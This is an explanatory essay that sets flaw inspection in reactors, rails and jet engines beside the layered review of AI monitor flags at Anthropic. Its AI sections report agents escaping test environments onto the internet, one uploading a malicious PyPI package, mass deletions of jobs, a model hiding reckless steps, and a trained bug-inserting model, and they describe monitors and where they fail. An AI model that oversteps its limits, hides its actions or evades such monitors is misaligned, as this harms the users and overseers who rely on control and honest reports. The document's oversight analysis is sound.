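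Two methods that use quite different physics can still tend to miss the same cracks, because some cracks are hard for any method to detect. Suppose half the cracks are deep and each method detects all of them, while half are shallow and each method detects 60%. Each method then detects 80% of cracks overall. Even if the two methods' errors are independent for any given crack, at least one method detects 92% of cracks, and both detect 68%. If each method had an 80% chance of detecting every crack, those figures would be 96% and 64%. Finding out how well two methods combine requires testing both on the same flaws.

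### PINC's results

The largest published comparison on nickel alloys came from the Program for the Inspection of Nickel Alloy Components, or PINC, which organisations in Japan, Sweden, South Korea, Finland and the United States set up after reactor parts began to leak. Cumblidge, Doctor and colleagues (2010), in *Results of the Program for the Inspection of Nickel Alloy Components*, report what its teams found in blocks with manufactured cracks. These are the averages for welds between different metals:

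| Method | Side tested | 5 mm deep | 10 mm | 15 mm | Chance of a false call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddy current (3 teams) | Inside | 88% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Conventional ultrasonics and phased array (1 team) | Outside | 62% | 94% | 99% | 14% |
| Conventional ultrasonics (5 teams) | Outside | 36% | 51% | 67% | 23% |
| Phased array (3 teams) | Outside | 36% | 51% | 66% | 24% |
| Potential drop (3 teams) | Both | 29% | 33% | 38% | 25% |

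Eddy current did best, and two of its three teams found all 27 flaws. But the comparison favored eddy current, because the cracks opened on the inside of the pipe, where its teams put their probes, while the ultrasonic teams had to work through the wall from outside. In a plant, inspectors can't reach many of these welds from the inside. Eddy current also doesn't guarantee a good result, since the third team had a 36% chance of a false call.

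Potential drop sends a current through the metal and measures the voltage between points on the surface. Because it works on a different principle from ultrasound, its errors should be more independent of ultrasound's. But in these trials its detection rates were close to its false-call rate, so its results gave almost no evidence of whether a defect was present.

The most direct evidence on confirmation comes from combining two ultrasonic techniques. The best team using only a phased array detected 83% of 10 mm cracks, and the best using only conventional probes detected 79%. If the two teams' errors were unrelated and an inspector accepted a crack reported by either team, the rules above predict 96% detection of 10 mm cracks, 60% detection of 5 mm cracks and a 14% chance of a false call. The corresponding figures for the team that used both techniques were 94%, 62% and 14%.

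The match is close, but it depends on picking the two best single-technique teams after the fact. Using the averages would instead give a prediction of 76% detection of 10 mm cracks and a 41% chance of a false call, far from the team's result. Cumblidge and colleagues warn that the team's skill may explain its score, and nobody tested the same people with one technique at a time.

They nevertheless recommend using several methods together, partly because one can find a flaw and another can measure it. The second method can also fail. In 2008 an eddy current test found a small crack in an outlet nozzle at the Ohi 3 reactor in Japan. Ultrasonics could not measure its depth well, and the engineers assumed it was fairly shallow and began to grind it out. By the time they had removed all of it, the hollow was about 21 mm deep.

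### When a negative result can close the case

A second test that finds nothing should lower the inspector's suspicion only as far as the test would have been likely to find the fault. In odds, the calculation is

odds of a crack afterwards = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

where d is the chance that the second test detects a crack of this kind and f is its chance of a false call. Suppose the earlier checks leave a 30% chance that an echo comes from a tight, tilted crack. A radiograph might have a 20% chance of showing such a crack and a 5% chance of a false call. If the radiograph is clear, the chance of a crack falls from 30% to 27%. An eddy current test from the cracked surface, with 95% detection and the same chance of a false call, would bring it down to about 2%.

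The clear radiograph doesn't justify ending the investigation, and three more like it wouldn't either if they all missed the crack because of its angle. A positive radiograph, however, would raise the chance of a crack from 30% to 63%, because radiography seldom shows a crack that isn't there.

At the North Anna power station in Virginia, tubes pass through the lid of the reactor vessel so that machinery above can move the control rods, and a weld seals each tube to the lid. *Ultrasonic Phased Array Evaluation of Control Rod Drive Mechanism (CRDM) Nozzle* (Cinson, Crawford and colleagues) reports that in 2002 inspectors found indications in 63 of 65 such welds at Unit 2, and that 42 had cracks bad enough to need repair. The owner replaced the lid. One of the tubes, nozzle 31, had deposits from leaking reactor water on its outside. Researchers later examined it with a range of methods before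 cutting it up.

In *An International Round-Robin Test of NDE Reliability for PWSCC*, Schuster, Cumblidge and colleagues explain why most of the methods did badly on the crack that leaked. The crack was tight and lay on a difficult surface, so direct viewing and a surface cast both missed it. It narrowed to under a hundredth of a millimetre wide less than a tenth of a millimetre below the surface, which left little room for penetrant. It also lay at a poor angle for ultrasonic probes inside the tube. Strips of intact metal bridged the crack in several places, which weakened the eddy current response but didn't hide it.

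The eddy current test gave 16 indications around the weld. As of 2007, other non-destructive methods had confirmed three of them, and the researchers had cut up only part of the weld. An inspector who required two methods to agree would have dismissed the other 13.

The cuts that Cumblidge and colleagues later reported show how bad that decision would have been. Six of the 16 indications were cracks deeper than the first cuts, which were 6 to 8 mm below the surface. Two of the six, including the one that leaked, went through the whole weld. Penetrant had marked three places, including two of the six deep cracks but neither of the two that went through the weld.

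| Eddy current indications | Number | Confirmed deep cracks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 6 (38%) |
| Penetrant also positive | 3 | 2 |
| Penetrant negative | 13 | 4 (31%) |

A negative penetrant result therefore reduced the chance of a deep crack only from 38% to 31%. The strength of the eddy current signal would not have identified the leaking crack either, because its response was 32% as strong as the calibration notch's, the same as that of an indication with no deep crack under it. Some of the ten unconfirmed indications could have been cracks too shallow to reach the first cut, rather than false calls.

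The plant's own examination had found all six cracks before the lid came out of service. The misses occurred in the laboratory, where the researchers tried the methods one at a time.

Penetrant did far better at the Mihama 2 reactor in Japan in 2007. An eddy current test gave 13 indications on the inside of a steam generator nozzle. Direct viewing found one of them, but penetrant confirmed all 13. Both plants had stress corrosion cracks in nickel alloy, so an inspector can't judge how far to trust a negative result from the method and the type of crack alone. For penetrant, the inspector also has to consider how open the crack is likely to be at the surface.

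### Hand tests after a rail detector car

Railways depend heavily on second tests because the first one has to be fast. A detector vehicle runs ultrasonic probes along the rail and reports suspect places, and a person then checks each one by hand. Evident's *How Nondestructive Testing Helps Keep Railways on Track* describes a common arrangement in which the lead vehicle sends each suspect location to a "chase car" that follows and verifies it. Herzog, a track-testing company, offers to stop and verify each suspect on the spot, or to test without stopping, which takes less track time.

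The hand tester normally uses ultrasound as well, so the physics is the same. But the tester can clean the rail, apply fresh liquid to carry the sound, hold the probe still and try several angles from both directions. The hand test is therefore a good check on errors caused by speed or poor contact, such as a false signal where a worn rail has lifted the vehicle's probe.

A hand probe is a poor check on anything that blocks sound in the rail itself. A flat crack just under the running surface can hide a more dangerous upright crack below it from both the vehicle's probe and the hand probe. If the tester gets no echo from underneath, they should record that sound did not reach that part of the rail. After non-stop testing, someone also has to find the suspect spot again from its recorded position, because a clean result from 200 mm further along the rail doesn't show that the spot is sound.

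Hand testing also means that the railway finds a crack only if both tests detect it. If the vehicle flags 90% of cracks and the hand tester confirms 85% of those, the railway finds about 77%. The hand tester's detection rate therefore matters as much as the vehicle's. Bruzek, Einbinder and Tunna (2026) studied how to estimate it with the help of computer models in *Application of MAPOD to Handheld Ultrasonic Rail Flaw Inspection*, for the US Federal Railroad Administration. The calculation assumes that somebody does the second test, which inspectors failed to do for a fan blade discussed later.

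### A second filter for AI flags

AI developers also need a slower check after a fast one, and they have mostly automated it. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its second-stage filter removed 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads both prompt and output. A summarising tool then helped pick out about 30 transcripts a week for a researcher.

To test this stage, staff inserted five transcripts that people had written for a red-teaming exercise into a day's traffic. The pipeline surfaced four. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from roughly 28% to 99%. The first-stage monitor, rather than the filter, may have missed the fifth. An early version of that monitor had flagged only four of the same five transcripts, and Anthropic does not specify which version was running.

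Taking the 80% at face value, here is what the filter would do to the earlier example, in which a monitor examined a million transcripts and flagged nine of the ten true cases:

| | True cases | Benign | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Kept by the filter | 7.2 | 500 | 1.4% |
| Discarded by the filter | 1.8 | 9,500 | 0.02% |

A reviewer would now read about 70 flags for each true case instead of 1,100, but the two stages together catch only 72% of true cases, while the monitor alone caught 90%. If the filter's real detection rate were 28%, only 2.5 of the ten cases would reach a person. The reviewer would notice little difference, because the queue would still hold about 500 flags, nearly all of them benign.

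The company can count exactly how much reading the filter saves, but it knows only very roughly how many true cases the filter loses. Reading a sample of the discarded flags would not help much, because at these rates only about one in 5,300 is a true case. Seeded transcripts are a more practical test. If the pipeline surfaced 40 of 50 seeded transcripts, the interval for its detection rate would shrink to between 66% and 90%.

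Even that result would apply only to the version tested. Anthropic wrote that it regularly updated the filters without measuring the effect on detection, and that it had not run a similar test on the filter for its other monitor. By contrast, a reactor inspector who changed a cable would have had to check the calibration again.

The filter is meant to pick out flags that look like routes to catastrophe, so a flag it rejects may still be a real problem, as the two mass deletions of computing jobs described earlier showed. A reviewer who treats such a flag as benign makes the same mistake as an inspector who rules out a tight crack because it doesn't show on a radiograph.

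### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for models that had reached the open internet also had two stages, but they were less alike. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first pass searched the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million escalated transcripts and found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

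A web address appears in the record whether or not the agent believed it was real, so the first stage did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the agent's conduct. Claude had to judge conduct only where such a trace existed. People could not have made those judgments, because reviewing 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take about 380 years of full-time work.

The result is still limited by how well Claude read those 9.2 million transcripts. The search found the four incidents again, which is reassuring, but the staff knew about them when they designed it. Either stage could have missed a case that looked quite different.

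The earlier, narrower search had a different weakness, in that it left out the batch with the fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company began the search after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search only the roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access.

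The wider search selected transcripts for review based on traces in the record. The narrow search had relied on what the company believed about its own test environments, and a wrong belief about those environments was how the models had got onto the internet in the first place.

### Which second checks are more independent

A monitor that read an agent's own reasoning accepted the agent's mistaken account, which raises the question of how much a second check depends on what the agent wrote. In a related experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 each output the model had received from its tools during the PyPI incident, without the preceding context. The fresh copies were much more likely to take the outputs as evidence of a real system.

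The model was the same each time and only the surrounding evidence changed, which suggests that a company can make a second check considerably more independent by restricting its input, even without using a different model. The experiment did not test whether a different model given the full transcript would do as well.

**Action logs** are the most obvious alternative source. The computers that the agent uses can record which commands ran, which files changed and which outside systems it contacted, regardless of what the agent says. Anthropic applies part of this idea in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, its coding tool, where a classifier checks each action before it runs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's messages or the output of its tools. A quick first pass decides whether to allow the action, and a slower pass with reasoning follows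 only if the first does not allow it. Auto mode has been the default on most of the company's individual and team plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that the two passes together wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real requests. They missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Leaving out the agent's explanations removes one way to mislead the classifier, but leaving out the tools' output also removes evidence. For example, a command to log in to a server looks the same whether the server is a practice target or a real company's, and the server's reply may be the only clue.

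When Anthropic tried its monitors on the internet incidents, each kind had different gaps. The auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three main incidents. New monitors that read the agent's reasoning would have caught all the incidents they were tried on except the PyPI one. The live blocking monitors Anthropic has since introduced caught this behaviour reliably, and the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents. Accepting an alert from any of the monitors would therefore catch more than requiring them to agree, but it would also produce more benign flags.

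Reviewers can use logs to check what an agent did only if its activity was recorded. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs while working for an employee whose AI use the company did not log. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this because it has no record.

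**A different model** gives some independence, though how much is uncertain. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and a plausible but false explanation in a transcript may mislead several of them. But even a check with very little independence can help. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation for harmful requests right after its own reply. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. Since June, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

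At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another monitor, not detection rates. A method that flagged exactly the same conversations as the classifier would be useless as a second check. Someone has to read a sample of the conversations where the two disagree to learn which was right. Self-assessment also looks mainly for misuse by the user, so the results don't show that a model would report its own misconduct as reliably.

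**Asking the person who set the task** can establish what that person wanted, which no log contains. In the example of the agent that deleted 12 files outside the agreed folder, the reviewer could ask the user whether they wanted those files deleted. It is better to name the files and ask before passing on the agent's explanation, since a user who has just read a sensible-sounding reason may agree with it. Users can also forget what they asked for, or want to avoid blame.

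This check doesn't help when the person is the suspect or when someone else has taken over the account. For stolen accounts, the August report points to evidence from many requests over time. Anthropic caught several attacks on customers' own systems only this way, because no single request looked harmful. A second check of one flagged conversation could not have caught them, however careful the check or capable the model.

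## Separating tolerable flaws from severe ones

Once a second test has confirmed a flaw, the owner has to decide whether to repair it. A welder who grinds out a small pore and refills the hole can introduce new flaws with the new weld metal. Schuster, Simonen and Doctor (2008), in *Fabrication Flaw Density and Distribution In Repairs to Reactor Pressure Vessel*, found that repairs were a significant source of flaws in reactor vessels. The larger flaws were mixtures of cracks, slag, pores and places where the metal had not fused. The American engineering code has no special rules for such repairs because it is based on the assumption that they are perfect. An owner may therefore do better to leave a flaw alone if someone can show that it is harmless.

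### Size, shape and the acceptance table

To measure a flaw's length, the inspector finds its strongest echo and slides the probe sideways until the echo falls by 6 decibels, to half its height. About half the beam is then missing the flaw, so the inspector marks an edge there and does the same on the other side. If the flaw is narrower than the beam, this method measures the beam's width instead, so it tends to oversize small flaws. Sullivan and Anderson (2014), in *Evaluation on the Feasibility of Using Ultrasonic Testing*, say that qualified inspectors oversize flaws of most sizes that matter in reactor vessels.

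Shape matters as well as size. If a plate under stress σ contains an elliptical hole at right angles to the pull, the stress at the hole's ends is

σ(1 + 2√(a/ρ))

where a is half the hole's length and ρ is the radius of its tip. For a round hole the two are equal, so the stress is 3σ whatever the size of the hole. For a narrow slit with a = 5 mm and ρ = 0.05 mm, it is 21σ. A rounded pore is therefore much less dangerous than a crack of the same length. American construction rules reject any crack in a new weld, however short, but accept short slag inclusions. The rules for plants already in service tolerate small cracks too.

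For those plants, the code has a table of the largest flaw depth allowed, as a percentage of the wall thickness. The limit is lower for long flaws than for short ones, because a long flaw has less sound metal beside it to share the load. A flaw within the limit can stay without further calculation, but one that exceeds it is a defect and can stay only if the owner justifies it by analysis.

### Comparing stress intensity with toughness

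The tip of a real crack is so sharp that the formula above gives an almost infinite stress, so engineers use a different quantity, the stress intensity factor:

K = Yσ√(πa)

Here a is the crack's depth and Y depends on its shape and position. For a long, shallow crack at the surface, Y is about 1.12. The crack starts to run when K reaches the steel's fracture toughness, which laboratories measure by pulling cracked specimens apart.

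Suppose a crack 10 mm deep lies across a stress of 150 megapascals (MPa). K is then 1.12 × 150 × √(π × 0.01), or 29.8 MPa√m. If the steel's toughness is 100 MPa√m, the crack should not run. The code also requires a safety factor. *Quasi-laminar flaw indications* (2015), by Bel V, the technical subsidiary of Belgium's nuclear regulator, gives this factor as √10 for normal operation. The limit is therefore 100/√10, or 31.6 MPa√m, and the crack just passes.

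Since K rises with the square root of crack depth, a factor of √10 on toughness is a factor of 10 on depth. The deepest crack allowed in this example is 11.3 mm, while the formula predicts fracture at about 113 mm, though it is not accurate for cracks that deep.

A tolerable crack can become a defect without growing if the steel around it becomes more brittle. Neutrons make reactor steel more brittle over the years, and cold steel is more brittle than hot. If the toughness fell to 60, the limit on K would be 19.0 and the deepest crack allowed would be 4.1 mm. The 10 mm crack would then be a defect, though its echo would look the same.

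A crack's direction also affects how severe it is. Pressure inside a vessel stretches the wall mainly along its surface, which pulls open a crack that runs into the wall. If the wall stress is 150 MPa and the crack is tilted only 15 degrees from the surface, the stress pulling its faces apart is 150 × sin² 15°, or 10 MPa. The engineer also has to include a sliding stress of about 37 MPa.

### Growth until the next inspection

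A crack that passes today must still pass at the next inspection. Its growth per cycle under repeated loading is usually calculated as C(ΔK)ᵐ, where ΔK is the range of stress intensity over the cycle and C and m come from tests on the metal. With typical textbook values for this kind of steel in air, the 10 mm crack would grow by about 0.0002 mm each time the plant started up and shut down, or 0.02 mm in a hundred cycles.

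Stress corrosion cracks can grow much faster. Suppose an inspector measures one at 6 mm, but the measurement could be 2 mm too low and such cracks grow by 1 mm a year. If the limit is 11.3 mm, the crack could reach it in (11.3 − 6 − 2)/1, or 3.3 years. The owner would inspect again well before then, partly to check the assumed growth rate.

### Flaws in an unused vessel

It is unrealistic to expect a large vessel to have no flaws. In *Characterization of Flaws in U.S. Reactor Pressure Vessels*, Schuster, Doctor and Heasler examined a vessel built for a cancelled nuclear plant. It had never been in service, so any flaws dated from its manufacture. Researchers call it PVRUF, after the Pressure Vessel Research User Facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where it was located.

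The team scanned 20 metres of weld in ten ways and found 2,500 indications. The largest group, 982, lay where the thick steel wall meets its stainless steel lining, and 978 of those were smaller than 2 mm. The weld metal near the inner surface had 98 planar indications. Indications were four times as dense in the welds as in the steel beside them. These counts come from ultrasonic scans made before anyone cut the vessel to check them, so some indications may not be flaws. Later work on the same vessel also found a partly crack-like 17 mm flaw in a weld repair.

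The small flaws near the inner surface are the main concern. In an emergency, cold water can flood a hot reactor vessel, and the rest of the wall then keeps the cooling inner surface from shrinking. This stretches the steel where it is coldest and most brittle. Sullivan and Anderson report that nearly all the calculated risk of a crack through the wall in such an event comes from flaws in the inner 25 mm, and that flaws only 2.5 mm deep contribute to it.

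An optional American rule for these emergencies therefore limits both the number of flaws in each size range and the size of any one flaw. Owners who use the rule must document every flaw at least 1.9 mm deep. They must also assess each flaw above the listed sizes individually, because a single one could account for a significant share of the permitted risk. That limit is one crack through the wall per million years of reactor operation.

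### Thousands of flakes at Doel 3 and Tihange 2

In June 2012, inspectors at the Doel 3 reactor in Belgium were looking for cracks just under the vessel's lining, a problem already known at a French plant. They found none, but their probes picked up several thousand indications in the steel itself. A scan through the full wall in July confirmed them. In September, inspectors found a smaller number at Tihange 2, whose vessel has the same design. FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015), the regulator's final evaluation, describes what followed.

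The indications were flat, typically 10 to 15 mm across, and lay almost parallel to the vessel's surface. Electrabel, which operated both reactors, could not cut samples from vessels it hoped to use again, so it had to infer the cause from the pattern. It concluded the indications were hydrogen flakes, small internal cracks that form when a large forging cools with too much hydrogen trapped in it. Bel V puts the danger level at about 0.8 parts per million of hydrogen and says the flakes appear below 200°C.

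The number, shape, direction and location of the indications all fitted hydrogen flaking. They lay in bands where carbon and other elements had concentrated as the steel solidified. Electrabel found no other plausible cause. FANC (2013) adds that the positions of the indications did not follow the pattern of neutron exposure, which counts against radiation as the cause. The factory's magnetic tests, which only detect flaws at right angles to the surface, would probably have missed flakes. FANC accepted hydrogen flaking as the "most likely" origin, and acknowledged in January 2013 that only cutting up the vessels could make it certain.

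Before allowing a restart, the regulator made Electrabel pressurise both vessels while acoustic sensors monitored them for cracking. The test revealed nothing unexpected, and the reactors restarted in June 2013. Electrabel still had to complete further tests.

Two of those tests went badly. Electrabel had obtained part of a French steam generator shell, VB395, which its manufacturer had rejected because it was full of hydrogen flakes. Technicians scanned a block of it, cut open about 100 flakes and compared their true sizes with the ultrasonic measurements. In February 2014, the comparison showed that the 2012 procedure had underestimated the size of a significant number of them, mainly because the software could leave out weakly reflecting parts of a flake. In March, samples of the same steel became much more brittle under neutron bombardment than the formula predicted. Electrabel shut both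 reactors down again.

### Why the count rose by about 60%

The inspectors corrected their procedure and scanned the vessels again in 2014. Bel V gives the counts for Doel 3, and World Nuclear News' *Further flaws found in Belgian reactor vessels* gives those for Tihange 2.

| Vessel | 2012 | 2014 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doel 3 | 8,062 | 13,047 | 62% |
| Tihange 2 | about 2,000 | 3,149 | about 57% |

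Bel V describes the rise at Doel 3 as "close to 70%", which is higher than its own counts support.

FANC attributes the increase mainly to lower reporting thresholds and a more sensitive probe. Bel V was not satisfied with this explanation at first. The inspectors had halved the echo height needed for a report, and the count in the 10 mm of steel nearest the lining of Doel 3's lower shell had roughly doubled, but halving the threshold on the test block had raised the count only from 9 to 10. Electrabel then examined two typical sectors of the vessel and found 104 new indications with echoes strong enough to pass the old threshold, so the new probe must have been responsible for those. The new indications near the lining were also about half as long, on average, as the old ones.

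The sizes were more alarming. The average indication in Doel 3's lower shell had increased from 10.1 to 17.0 mm, and the longest from 68 to 179 mm. A single hydrogen flake more than about 30 mm long is practically impossible, so either the flakes had grown in service or the instrument was reporting neighbouring flakes as one. Electrabel compared the large indications with the 2012 data and found groups of smaller ones whose echoes merged at the lower threshold. Bel V also asked about large indications with no counterpart in the 2012 data. The longest of these was 55 mm, and the largest also had several separate peaks. A crack that had grown in service would also have a flat new edge with a strong, even echo, but nobody saw such an echo.

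To test for growth directly, Electrabel analysed the 2012 and 2014 recordings with the same thresholds and sizing method. It found no new indications and no growth. This is better evidence than the raw counts, but the reactors had run for less than a year between the scans. Bel V called the result positive but said it did not prove the flakes were stable.

### Grouping and screening the flakes

Two cracks close together can raise the stress at each other's tips, so engineers treat them as one larger crack. Electrabel grouped two flakes if their interaction raised the stress intensity by more than 6%. It drew a box around each flake or group, then replaced the contents with the largest circular crack that would fit in the box.

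Electrabel changed its grouping rules between the two safety cases. In 2012, it had based them on two-dimensional calculations for pairs of cracks. With the denser 2014 map, those rules would have produced more and larger groups, and some would probably have exceeded the acceptable size. Electrabel replaced them with less cautious rules based on three-dimensional calculations. Bel V agreed that this method was better, but objected that the company could not simply relax a screening test that its vessels were about to fail. It also pointed out that the pairwise calculation ignores the other flakes around each pair in a dense cluster. Electrabel had already widened its grouping distances by 20%, and agreed to check typical clusters with all their flakes. Bel V accepted the rules for these two vessels only.

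Electrabel then compared each flake or group with the largest acceptable size, and required it to be less than half that size. More than 99.75% passed. The company modelled the rest in detail, and at Doel 3 the worst was 32% of the largest acceptable size.

FANC commissioned an independent review, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL Evaluation of Electrabel Safety Cases for Doel 3 / Tihange 2*. Electrabel's screening had left 37 flaws for detailed analysis. Oak Ridge applied the code's limit without halving it and found that four of them failed, all in accidents where the reactor loses its coolant. It then modelled one of the four in detail, found that the flaw passed, and saw no need to model the other three. Oak Ridge reported that only 11 flaws had a stress intensity high enough for the steel's loss of toughness to matter, and that those had a large margin.

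This was a real but partial check. Oak Ridge did not review the ultrasonic inspection or recalculate how fast the flakes would grow. It had also done some work for Electrabel on the 2012 case. Oak Ridge refers to 18,000 flaws, while the counts for the two vessels add up to 16,196. FANC does not explain the difference in its report, but it is too small to affect the percentages much.

Electrabel calculated that no flake at Doel 3 would grow by more than 3.19% in 40 years. When it removed one pessimistic assumption, that figure fell to 0.2%. Electrabel's figure for Tihange 2 was 1.66%, while Bel V gives 1.2%, and this difference is also unexplained.

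### Objections to the restart

In early 2015, two professors, Walter Bogaerts and Digby Macdonald, argued publicly that hydrogen from the reactor's water could collect inside the flakes, build up pressure and make them grow. FANC asked four Belgian professors to investigate. They heard both sides and consulted three specialists, two of whom Bogaerts had recommended. The specialists were not persuaded. Electrabel's measurements on flaked steel had found very little hydrogen, and in a separate note, FANC (2015) cites the company's argument that the stress across nearly parallel flakes is too low to make them grow. The four professors still asked for two more sets of calculations, which Electrabel supplied.

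The test block's brittleness was harder to explain, and nobody found its cause. The flakes probably did not cause it, because samples with and without flakes had become equally brittle and a flaked German forging had behaved as predicted. Electrabel called the French steel an outlier, and Bel V thought this likely but not soundly demonstrated for the most heavily flaked parts of the two vessels. As a precaution, Electrabel assumed that its own steel would undergo the same extra embrittlement.

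Eight of the nine outside experts who reviewed that method accepted it. An appendix to the International Expert Review Board's *Doel 3* (2015) sets out the ninth's concern about the margins. The regulator partly shared the concern and made Electrabel revise its formula before accepting it.

Bel V also raised an objection that no calculation could answer. Safety analyses for nuclear plants assume that the reactor vessel never breaks, and that assumption depends on steel of the highest quality. Bel V called the flaking a "major deviation" from that standard and said that nothing could restore the quality. Its approval meant only that the vessels were fit for service. After the decision, Greens/EFA's critique *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in the Belgian NPPS* (January 2016) still treated the flaws' factory origin and lack of growth as the owner's claims.

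In November 2015, FANC allowed the reactors to restart and run until they turned 40, in 2022 and 2023. It required another scan after the next operating cycle and then at least every three years. World Nuclear News' *Belgian reactor vessels show no new inclusions* reports that the first of these scans found no new flakes in either vessel.

The strongest evidence for tolerating the flakes was their direction and the low stress on them, which leave a wide margin even if the steel is more brittle than expected. The evidence about the steel itself was weaker, because the engineers allowed for an effect they could not explain.

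### Ranking AI flags by severity

A reviewer who has confirmed that an AI system did something wrong must also decide whether the flaw is tolerable or severe, but has no acceptance table to consult. The reviewer can use four considerations instead.

**Possible harm** comes first, and it depends on what the system could reach as well as what it did. An unauthorised command might do nothing in a sealed test environment but destroy customers' data on a live server. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far but also probably its greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

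The next factor is **reversibility**. Anthropic relies on monitoring after the fact partly because staff can undo many of the actions it worries about. They can restore a deleted file from a backup, but they can't recall a password that has reached the public internet.

**Repetition** can make small cases serious. One use of a login without permission may be a slip, but forty uses by the same agent suggest that something is wrong with its training or its access. The reviewer should assess related flags together, as inspectors do with neighbouring flakes. Electrabel had a tested rule for how close two flakes must be to be assessed together, but nobody has one for flags, so reviewers have to decide whether two flags share a cause.

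**Evidence of intent** matters more for judging future risk than for judging the damage already done. The clearest evidence is concealment. In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless steps to finish a task and then seemed to hide them. A system that hides its actions may do so again, and its own account is less reliable. Intent is the hardest of the four to establish, as Anthropic's change of mind about the PyPI incident showed, so a low rating should not depend on it alone.

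Here is how the four apply to three cases from earlier sections:

| Case | Possible harm | Reversible? | Repeated? | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes 12 files outside the agreed folder (invented example) | Small, unless the files were important | Yes, if a backup exists | Check earlier runs | No sign |
| Mass deletions of computing jobs | Lost work and delay | Partly; staff can rerun jobs but not recover the time | At least twice | Anthropic calls them inadvertent |
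| Malicious package uploaded to PyPI | Fifteen outside systems installed it | Only partly | One of four internet incidents | Disputed |

The mass deletions show the risk of rating severity too early. The second-stage filter discarded both flags before a reviewer saw them, probably because it favoured flags that looked like routes to catastrophe. The company's April risk assessment focuses on six such routes, including a model copying itself out of its control and a model sabotaging safety research, and explicitly excludes "honest mistakes". A filter built around those priorities could work as intended and still discard an accident in which staff lost a great deal of work.

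In these two cases, the filter in effect rated severity before any person had established what had happened, the reverse of the inspector's order. Some of this is unavoidable with so many flags. But a company that also cares about ordinary damage needs to set the filter to catch it, for example by always sending large deletions to a reviewer.

### Why a tolerable flag needs a review date

Engineers can say how large a flake may grow before it is dangerous, and roughly how long that would take, using a theory they have tested on many broken specimens. Nobody can do the same for AI conduct, for example by measuring a minor misuse of credentials and predicting when it will become a major one.

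Small failures in AI systems may grow. Anthropic's assessment describes "emergent misalignment", in which training accidentally rewards a narrow and perhaps fairly harmless kind of misbehaviour, and the model then misbehaves in different and possibly more dangerous ways. This description doesn't include a growth rate, so a reviewer can't use it to work out how long a particular failure will stay small.

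Anthropic also argues that because its earlier models showed no sign of pursuing dangerous goals in wide use, a similar new model probably won't either. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability was larger than those between previous releases.

A model can also start to behave worse without being changed, just as a safe crack can become dangerous when the pressure rises. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after several sessions that shared the same memory file. The company's pre-release audit missed the behaviour, but its monitors detected it. Anthropic noted that such a model would do no harm in the company's current work, but might if staff gave it a new tool or used it in a new way.

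The Belgian case shows that this contrast has limits, since the engineers had a tested theory and still had two bad surprises within a year of the first restart. But they could measure how much the new results reduced their safety margin and decide whether enough was left. A reviewer who rates a flag as tolerable has no margin to measure. The rating means that the known harm is small and that nobody has yet seen a reason to expect worse.

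Such a rating should therefore expire. FANC allowed one operating cycle before the first new scan and up to three years after that. The interval for a flag should be shorter, because AI developers replace their models within months. A new model, a new tool, wider permissions or another similar flag should prompt an earlier review. At each review, the company should run the old monitor at its old settings alongside any new one, as Electrabel did with its 2012 thresholds. Otherwise it can't tell whether a rise in flags comes from the AI system or from the monitor.

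## How real faults were dismissed as noise

An owner can set a review date for a flaw only after somebody has recognised it. Two airliner fan blades and two reactor welds went back into service even though inspectors already had data showing signs of a crack in each. Anthropic kept using flawed training tasks after its monitors had flagged them. The fan blade records are detailed enough to identify which check would probably have exposed the mistake. The records are less detailed for the welds and least detailed for the AI case.

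### United 1175: the same spot in 2010 and 2015

In February 2018, a United Airlines Boeing 777 was about 120 miles from Honolulu, with 378 people aboard, when a fan blade in its right engine broke off near the base. Most of the engine's front casing fell into the sea, and fragments made two small holes in the fuselage. The crew shut down the engine and landed, and nobody was hurt.

The blade was hollow, made of titanium alloy and about a metre long, and the crack had started on the inside, where nobody could see it. Pratt & Whitney, which made the engine, used thermal acoustic imaging to look for such cracks. A technician coats the blade with heat-conducting paint and vibrates it with sound. If the blade has a crack, the crack's faces rub together and warm up, and a thermal camera records a warm spot on the surface above. A computer enhances the images, and an inspector decides what caused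 each spot.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the blade's records for its *Aviation Incident Final Report* and found that an inspection in March 2010 had shown a small indication where the crack later broke through, and one in July 2015 had shown a larger indication in the same area. Both times, the inspectors blamed a defect in the paint and passed the blade. The 2015 record carries the note "paint". The engine completed another 1,464 flights before the blade failed.

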